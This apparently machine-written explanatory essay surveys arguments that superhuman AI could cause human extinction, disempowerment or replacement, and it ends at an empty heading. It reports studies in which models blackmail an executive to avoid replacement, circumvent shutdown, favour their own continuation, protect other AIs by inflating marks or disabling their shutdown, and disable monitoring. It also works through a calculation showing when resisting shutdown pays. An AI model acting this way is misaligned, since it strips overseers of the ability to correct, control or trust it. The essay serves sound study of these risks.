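# Whether superhuman AI would lead to human extinction or replacement, and how the argument differs from The Terminator

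## What do extinction, replacement and superhuman AI mean here?

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could kill everyone, or could push humans out of their current position on Earth. Other researchers think this very unlikely, and a few would welcome a version of it. The idea is older than the electronic computer. It is easy to misread because people on all sides use phrases like "the end of humanity" for very different outcomes, including some in which nobody dies.

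### Superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is an AI system, or a population of them, that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, including planning and research. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they don't qualify because they outperform people at only one task. The definition includes populations because a million copies of a system no cleverer than a good engineer, working day and night and sharing what they learn, might out-think any human institution.

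The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) drew a finer scale in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Superhuman AI starts at roughly AI+. Chalmers also chose to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside the question of consciousness. A machine that produces better plans and designs than any person will change the world whether or not it has experiences.

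### Four outcomes that people run together

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment. Replacement is a fourth outcome, which can occur alone or with any of the others.

Extinction is the death of every living human being. A disaster that kills billions falls short of it if some people survive. Suppose a group uses AI tools to develop a disease, and the disease kills everyone. The data centres run until the power stations stop, and then they stop too. Humanity is extinct and no machine has taken its place. (Extinction does end human influence and human industry as well, simply because nobody is left to have either. The case shows that extinction needs no AI successor and no earlier loss of control to machines.)

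Irreversible collapse is the permanent loss of the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may survive. For example, the automated systems behind electricity, finance and shipping could fail together, and a war could follow. The survivors would farm in scattered villages and govern themselves. No AI would be running, because there would be no power for it, but the knowledge and materials needed to restart industry would be permanently lost. Permanence is the hard part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki count even centuries of ruin as recoverable if a way to rebuild exists.

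Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the course of civilisation, even if people survive and live well. It could happen without superhuman AI. Governments and firms could hand credit, policing and supply to thousands of narrow programs, none with more general intelligence than a person, until nobody understands the whole system or has the authority to change it. People would then have no control, despite still being the most intelligent beings on the planet. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing whether people can still use their institutions to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates.

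Replacement means that AI takes over humans' role as the dominant intelligence on Earth, whether or not people survive. It is the hardest of the four to picture without the others. The clearest example is a world in which AI does almost all the research, management and planning, while people can still change its goals or shut it down. Everyone is alive and civilisation flourishes, but humans are no longer the dominant intelligence. Whether this could last is debatable. If people keep that control only formally, they have been disempowered as well as replaced.

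In a "takeover", AI systems seize control against human wishes. The term describes how control passes to AI, so it is not a fifth outcome. People can also give control away gradually, through decisions that are each sensible, and the outcome can be the same.

These distinctions affect any attempt to estimate the risk. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, let E be any of the three permanent endpoints, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once the catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki then split the total probability into two parts:

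P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

As an invented example, a 10% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards make the first part 2% (10% × 20%). The second part covers permanent loss without a disaster, such as gradual disempowerment. Anyone who considers only disasters is setting this part to zero, usually without arguing for it. Sienicki and Sienicki put no figures of their own into the formula. They argue that showing AI could cause terrible disruption does not show that it could kill everyone, and that an argument for extinction has to explain why scattered survivors would die as well.

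### From Butler to Bostrom

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. It applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler suggested that people keep making the machines they find useful, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He expected machines to become humanity's successors "in the supremacy of the earth", which in the terms above is replacement and disempowerment without extinction. He thought people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would "continue to exist, nay even to improve", under the machines' kind treatment.

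Butler also saw that the machines of 1863 needed people because they could not reproduce. If mankind ceased, they would be "as badly off or even worse". He thought this dependence might end, because people have an interest in building machines that build machines. The letter is half a joke (Butler looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but he ends by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. He adds that if they cannot, their servitude to machines has already begun.

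Alan Turing, who had worked out the basic theory of computing in the 1930s, took up the subject in two radio talks. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he said that even if people might keep thinking machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought the danger from machines was much closer and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 novel, which incorporated his letter. Turing did not say how the machines would take control or what they would do with it.

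In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was responding to, among others, a computer pioneer who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a human when people could produce human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

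Chalmers turned this into an argument whose premises a critic can reject one at a time: there will be AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans), and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (AI far more intelligent than humans). He added that faster processors could speed up the process. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Physics rules out the infinite version, but Chalmers thought it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit. The weak point is the assumption that each generation of machines can keep improving the next. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the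 difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows down instead of accelerating. Chalmers also allowed for "defeaters" that could stop the explosion: a disaster, a lack of interest, or a decision to prevent it.

Good's paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. But in a 1998 autobiographical note, which the writer James Barrat found and describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought people could not stop the machines from taking over because of international competition.

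The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these scattered remarks into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and listed the advantages of running on computer hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second, and software is easy to copy, unlike a brain. He argued that expert programming skill might be enough to start the process Good described, even in a system that was mediocre at other things. He also shifted attention from whether machines would gain power to what they would use it for. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human goals could outmanoeuvre people, and might hide the conflict until they could no longer stop it.

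### AI in December 2026

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Sixteen years later, AI systems do some kinds of mental work better than almost anyone. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same month METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new measurements of how long a task AI can handle. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that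 matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original measurements had shown that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newsroom America adds that models' judgement is improving more slowly; when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. There is also early evidence on Good's feedback loop, from METR's examination of Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's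 own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. None of this yet amounts to superhuman AI, because AI still falls far short in open-ended work.

### Alignment, and three routes to the outcomes

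An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour serve the people it affects, and misaligned if they do not. Alignment is different from ability. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* says the danger is AI that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. On that view, a misaligned system becomes more dangerous as its ability grows. Alignment is also different from obedience. A system that helps a terrorist on request is obedient, but it is not aligned with the people the terrorist means to kill.

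In 1959, Good wrote that machine-designed machines might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Such an aim is hard to write down correctly. Muehlhauser's example is Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines are instructed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do this by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. Getting even a well-chosen aim into the machine is also difficult, because a system that learns from training may pick up a goal that resembles the intended one in every test and departs from it later.

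Researchers have described three routes by which AI could bring about extinction, disempowerment or replacement, and none requires a machine that turns on its makers out of hostility, as in *The Terminator*. The first is the indifferent pursuit of goals, in which a capable system pursues an aim unrelated to people and takes the resources they need to live. The Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organisation, summed up this danger as "Indifference, Not Malice". The second is selection among AI systems, in which the variants best at getting themselves copied or kept in use become the most common, whether or not they are good for people. The third is gradual displacement, in which firms, governments and individuals keep choosing machines over people because the machines do the job better or more cheaply, until little in the economy or the state depends on humans and they have lost the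 means to reverse it.

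## Why would a more intelligent AI harm people it does not hate?

The argument from indifferent goals works only if two claims are true. The first is that superhuman AI could get its way even if people tried to stop it. The second is that it would have reasons to act in ways that hurt people, even though nobody gave it a harmful aim and it has nothing against them.

### Power and the gorilla problem

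Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's main textbook, supports the first claim with an analogy called the gorilla problem. You On AI's *Stuart Russell* retells it this way: the ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged about ten million years ago, humans became more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans decide. Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* points out that gorillas are intelligent, social animals but have almost no influence over their own fate. People who clear a forest for a farm or a mine usually want the land and have nothing against gorillas. Gorillas still exist, and some humans work hard to protect them, so the analogy by itself points to disempowerment more than to extinction.

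Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has said that the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Other possible examples are shareholders who sack cleverer chief executives and politicians who overrule their scientific advisers. But these cases involve small differences in ability between humans, and the less clever party can rely on courts and police staffed by other humans.

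One reason to expect a much larger gap with AI is the speed and ease of copying that Bostrom stressed. It takes more than ten years to train a surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A developer who has trained one AI system to do a job can run a hundred thousand copies of it the same afternoon, if enough computers are available. Copies may also coordinate better than people do, because they can pool what they learn and might not need the contracts, wages and supervision that get human strangers to work together. Coordination is the least certain of these advantages, because two copies that each aim to keep themselves running would be in conflict if there were only enough computing power for one.

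The gorilla analogy has two weak points. The first is that human dominance depends on more than brains. For a few hundred thousand years, people with brains about as large as ours lived as scattered hunter-gatherers and had no power over the future of gorillas. Their descendants gained that power through farming, tools, trade, writing and larger populations, most of it in the last 12,000 years. Similarly, a brilliant AI on a single server has no factories or army. This objection is weaker than it once was, because developers train AI on much of what humans have written, which gives it knowledge that early humans lacked. Firms are also giving it computers, money and access to their systems. But an AI would still need time to turn intelligence into control, and people might notice in the meantime.

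The second weak point is that gorillas did not design humans. AI developers choose their systems' goals, test the systems before release and keep the ability to switch them off, though they do all of this imperfectly. Russell dismisses the off switch as an answer, writing that people who rely on it talk as if superintelligent machines were "too stupid to think of that possibility". His reply assumes that the machine would have a motive to avoid being switched off.

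### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. On this view, kindness does not follow from intelligence, though many people expect it to. A machine could out-think every living physicist and still aim only at making paperclips, to use Bostrom's stock example. It would not come to see this goal as silly, because it would judge every plan, including a plan to change its goal, by the number of paperclips that result. The idea goes back to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them.

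The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not which goals developers will actually produce. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew on economics to argue that we can still partly predict what a machine would do without knowing its goal. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, summarises his argument as four sub-goals that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to have. It would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody needs to program these in, because they help with almost any objective. Bostrom's similar list adds better technology. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes, he argued that even agents with no intrinsic interest in survival would often "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival". Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch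 coffee, which has a reason to stay operational because it can't otherwise complete the task.

Suppose an AI system has a task worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes.

Leave the off switch alone: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Prevent shutdown: 1 × 0.9 = 0.90

Preventing shutdown gains the AI 0.09, so it is worth doing unless it loses the AI more than 0.09 in other ways. The calculation doesn't include any fear of death, and the task could be anything from curing a disease to sorting invoices.

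The result depends heavily on the numbers, and three changes to them account for much of the later debate. First, people might catch the attempt. If they do so with probability *d* and then always shut the system down, the attempt is worth (1 − *d*) × 0.9, which beats 0.81 only if *d* is below 10%. If the system puts *d* at 20%, the attempt is worth 0.72, so it should leave the switch alone. Worryingly, the same system with the same goal should behave differently once it is good enough to avoid detection.

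Second, the stakes might be larger. If the system expects to do a thousand such tasks and an early shutdown would end them all, preventing the shutdown gains 90 instead of 0.09. Long-term and open-ended goals therefore create much stronger incentives to prevent shutdown than short tasks do.

Third, the system might care about something besides the task. If it counts defying people as a loss of 0.2, resistance is worth 0.70 and it will allow the shutdown. Russell proposes a more systematic version, in which the machine defers to people because it is uncertain what its true objective is. For example, an action might be worth 1 to people with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and only the person at the switch can tell which. Acting regardless is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Leaving the person free to intervene is worth 0.9, because the person blocks the bad case. The machine therefore has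 a reason to keep the switch working, unless it becomes certain of what people want or decides that the person is a poor judge.

A more intelligent AI might harm people it does not hate because they could switch it off or build a rival with a different goal. People also occupy land and use energy and materials that the AI could use for its own ends. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's often-repeated version, the AI has no feelings about you either way, but "you are made out of atoms" that it could use for something else.

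Harm could also come from the way a machine carries out an instruction. Russell imagines telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. The philosopher David Thorstad put this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on moral grounds. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he takes this as evidence that a system trained on human language won't read its instructions so crudely. That is a fair reply to the cancer story but a weaker one to the general worry, because a system could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist understands a victim's wishes without sharing them.

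### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known recent statement of the whole argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They start with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can read those numbers as a programmer reads code, so when a model threatens a journalist, its developers can't look up a faulty line and correct it.

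Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards success, and that systems succeed more often when they pursue goals persistently. They therefore expect training to produce systems with goals, but not the goals the trainers intended. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise end up pursuing substitutes for helpfulness. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that such goals would match human values.

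The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that people would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI, even though they can't foresee how it would win. Similarly, anyone who plays the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose without knowing which moves it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI would then take the resources people need to live, and everyone would die. They want a worldwide halt to the development of more general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

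The claim about weights is largely uncontroversial. The chess comparison is weaker, because chess gives both sides the same pieces, while a new AI system would start with very few. A decent amateur can beat Stockfish if it starts without most of its pieces. The biggest gap in the argument is the step from "its goals aren't exactly ours" to "it kills us all". Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. The book's answer is that a powerful enough system pushes whatever it values to an extreme, and very few goals are best served by a world full of healthy, free people. That answer assumes the system puts no significant weight on people. Reviewers were divided over the book, and several thought its certainty was unjustified. The psychologist Gary Marcus found the situation worrying, but not nearly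 as worrying as the book suggests.

### Machines that never evolved

A more basic objection is that the argument wrongly attributes animal drives to machines. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors, who used intelligence to compete for rank and mates. But intelligence doesn't create that drive by itself, any more than horns do. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary. Female Asian elephants are also highly intelligent, and they live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over females. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They argue that AI never needed a survival instinct because it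 never went through natural selection, and so "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it".

This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that wants to rule, but it does not address the shutdown argument, in which a system with no survival instinct still resists being turned off because staying on helps with its task. Both sides agree that intelligence brings no goals of its own, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun infer that machines will do as people tell them, while Bostrom infers that everything depends on whether people can specify and instil the right goals. Russell also rejects the film plot. In a 2019 New York Times essay, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, he wrote that the problem isn't a robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans.

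AI may also not have escaped evolution's influence. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes language models acting as creatures that needed energy in a simulated world. Nobody told them to survive, but every model acted as if survival mattered. Some put themselves first, others gave up resources for the group, and others concentrated on reproducing. According to the paper, people evolved to care about survival and their writing is full of it, so a model that learns to predict their writing picks up the same patterns. But a simulation that looks so much like a survival story may have prompted the models to act one out, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave when doing office work. Selection among AI systems could be another source of such drives.

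### How far do instrumental goals generalise?

Bostrom claims that power, resources and survival would be useful for many goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. Philosophers have pointed out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to pursue world domination, because that would delay the delivery.

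J. Dmitri Gallow tests the second claim with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants Bostrom that Sia has desires, that she acts rationally on them, and that they are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that in a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to choose either, because for every set of desires that favours the first option, a mirror-image set favours the second. This is true even if one option is to resist shutdown and the other is to allow it.

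Things change when one choice leads to others. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take prize A today, which ends the game, or wait and pick one of four other prizes later. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a one-in-five chance that she takes A. Gallow concludes that such an agent tends to favour choices that leave more choices open. It also tends to favour outcomes that leave less to chance and, in many situations, to keep its current desires. He thinks the thesis is partly right for these reasons, but he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or self-improvement.

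Keeping options open is not the same as staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to choose roulette, because more possible plans begin that way. Gallow also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

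Thorstad distinguishes Bostrom's two claims from a third that a catastrophe also requires, which is that agents will pursue power to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, because other values hold them back. Thorstad sees no proof that AI systems will lack such values. He also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seemed to settle the matter mathematically. They modelled shutdown as a dead end, a state with no exits, and showed that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, the best policy tends to avoid dead ends. Thorstad replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents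 should now choose to enter it. Either Dreamland is an easy safety measure, or that prediction is silly and the number of available states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

Some doubts concern single items on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. Gallow, by contrast, considers goal protection the most plausible item on the list, because an agent comparing futures in advance will usually prefer one in which it still wants what it wants now. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. The shutdown example assumes that it means raising the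 probability of success.

The most useful reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and proves that under several natural definitions of it, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose more power than less. But many real options can't be ranked by power. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants protection from the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the few good ones. These are different kinds of power, and we can't predict which one an agent will prefer without knowing its goals.

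The uncertainty shrinks when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can get whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be of little use for predicting an agent's behavior in a world like today's, where power is spread out and grabbing it is risky, but much more useful when a system has a good chance of overpowering everyone. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, since aligning such agents may not be hard.

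Gallow and Tarsney reason about agents whose goals are unknown or drawn at random. Developers train their systems to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which should make dangerous goals rarer than in a random draw. Developers also train them to finish long tasks despite obstacles, which could make resistance more common. Neither effect can be settled by reasoning alone, and Gallow ends by asking for empirical work.

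### Tests on current models

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 models from several companies by giving each a harmless business task and control of email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a system that had opposing goals, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail seem like the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

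Some models also misbehaved when the firm's plans conflicted with their assigned goal but nobody threatened to replace them, so self-preservation can't be the whole explanation. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. Anthropic knew of no cases of models misbehaving this way in actual use.

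Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler test. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that carrying on would trigger a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

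Researchers at Google DeepMind read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote down in the same test. They concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. It stopped resisting when they made clear that shutdown took priority. The Palisade researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a will to live, and that they also thought the models were trying to complete the task. But they disputed that clearer wording always stops the resistance.

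This disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Omohundro's argument predicts that a system will resist shutdown in order to finish its work, so "it was only trying to finish the task" doesn't refute him. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its assigned job, from general instrumental convergence, where training has made it protect itself whatever the job. The shutdown tests are evidence for the narrow kind, and a clear instruction usually overrides it. Thorstad adds that no model in Palisade's tests was doing anything that could have seriously hurt people, so the results are little evidence of whether a system would resist shutdown in the middle of a catastrophe.

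Later tests tried to remove the pressure to finish a task. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same figures twice, once in the role of the current system and once as the proposed replacement. Thirteen of the 23 favoured their assigned system in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the improvement was under two percentage points, where the choice was most open to argument, and models that reasoned for longer usually showed less of it. Some of this may be ordinary advocacy, as when a person playing a salesman recommends the product.

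*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports tests by Dawn Song's group at Berkeley and colleagues at Santa Cruz. They gave seven models jobs in which honest work would lead to the shutdown of another AI. All seven sometimes protected the other AI, for example by inflating its marks or disabling the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials with a partner it had worked well with. The instrumental argument does not obviously predict this, since the other AI's survival doesn't help with the task. Imitation of human loyalty seems at least as likely an explanation. Song's group doesn't know the cause, and lists role-play and an overly broad idea of harm among the possibilities.

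Kahn also reports a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, which found that earlier results such as the blackmail depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without that emphasis, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and businesses almost never write such prompts. Chin describes a similar pattern in 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when it had a strongly worded goal, and in under 1% without one. Song says her prompts contained no such language, so this explanation doesn't cover the loyalty results.

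Real incidents are rarer. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of roughly 141,000 test records found three of them. These breaches are not evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

Training can reduce the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, describes training Claude on safety principles and on stories about AI behaving well. Chin reports that the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original test. This is progress, and it counts against the idea that capable models must resist replacement. But today's models would find it hard to get away with resistance, and under the shutdown calculation,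 any system that expects people to catch it would behave well. A zero on a well-known test therefore doesn't show whether a system accepts shutdown or just sees no point in resisting yet.

Removing one bad behaviour has not removed the others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers in new simulated dilemmas. In Song's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to do work that would get another AI shut down. Unlike most of the other models, it refused openly, telling its users that the shutdown would be unethical and that the other system deserved an appeal.

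## Does natural selection favour AI over humans?

Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI is starting to go through it now. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become the main force shaping AI because competition will weaken the measures people take to keep AI safe. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their future.

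According to the argument, natural selection can favour AI systems that are hard to switch off, even if they don't want to survive and haven't worked out why they should resist. Suppose a company uses two AI systems. It can turn one off with a click, but the other runs the payroll, the stockroom and the phones, and turning it off would stop work for a week. When the company cuts costs, it drops the first system because that is easier, and later it buys an upgrade of the second.

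Hendrycks dismisses the paperclip story. He says that in a world with many competing AI systems, one with a senseless obsession would lose out to rivals without it. But he expects trouble even if some developers build AI that cares about people, because others will build less scrupulous systems and those will spread faster.

### Variation, retention and fitness

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes. Members of a population must differ from one another, new members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must have higher fitness, meaning they pass into the next generation at a higher rate.

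Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Early browsers such as Netscape could show little more than static pages. Later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers, and people installed the ones they liked. Users left Internet Explorer as it came to seem slow and unsafe. Microsoft then built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a competitor without any biology involved.

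He thinks AI meets the conditions at least as easily. There will be many different systems, because an army, a bank and a teenager want different things from AI and will adapt it accordingly. New systems resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and training methods, or train a new model on an old one's output. People use and copy some systems far more than others.

It's hard to dispute that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but only because they are so easy to meet. Hendrycks's own examples of things that meet them include languages, legal systems, car designs and musical genres, and nobody fears that natural selection will favour those over humans. He replies that car designs aren't agents, political parties can't exist without people, and most other species don't compete with us very hard, whereas AI might be an agent, independent of people and a strong competitor all at once.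 That may be right, but then the danger comes from those extra features and from which kinds of AI spread, and meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't establish either.

### Why competition might reward fewer constraints

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI systems goals along with limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its system never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its system not to get caught. The two systems behave identically most of the time, but the second breaks the law when it can profit from doing so unnoticed. Over thousands of decisions, the less careful company earns more, and competitors copy its approach.

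The extra options aren't always an advantage, though. A customer may pay more for a system that can't cheat, just as people prefer an accountant who won't steal even when nobody is looking. The less constrained system does better mainly where misconduct is profitable and hard to detect, which is much more common in some industries than in others.

In a starker example, Hendrycks supposes that leaders at war see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AI more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they don't, because the enemy has already done so. If autonomy would otherwise bring victory, the gamble looks worthwhile to them unless losing control is at least ten times as bad as losing the war. Human extinction surely is, but leaders who expect defeat to destroy their country may not see it that way. If both sides take the gamble and their risks are independent, the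 chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Hendrycks also sees the pattern in the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Today's neural networks learn their own rules and sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted. Developers accepted this loss of understanding because the newer systems could do much more. This is good evidence that people will trade transparency for ability, but weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish AI, since a system can be impossible to understand and still do what its users want.

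### Selfish without meaning to be

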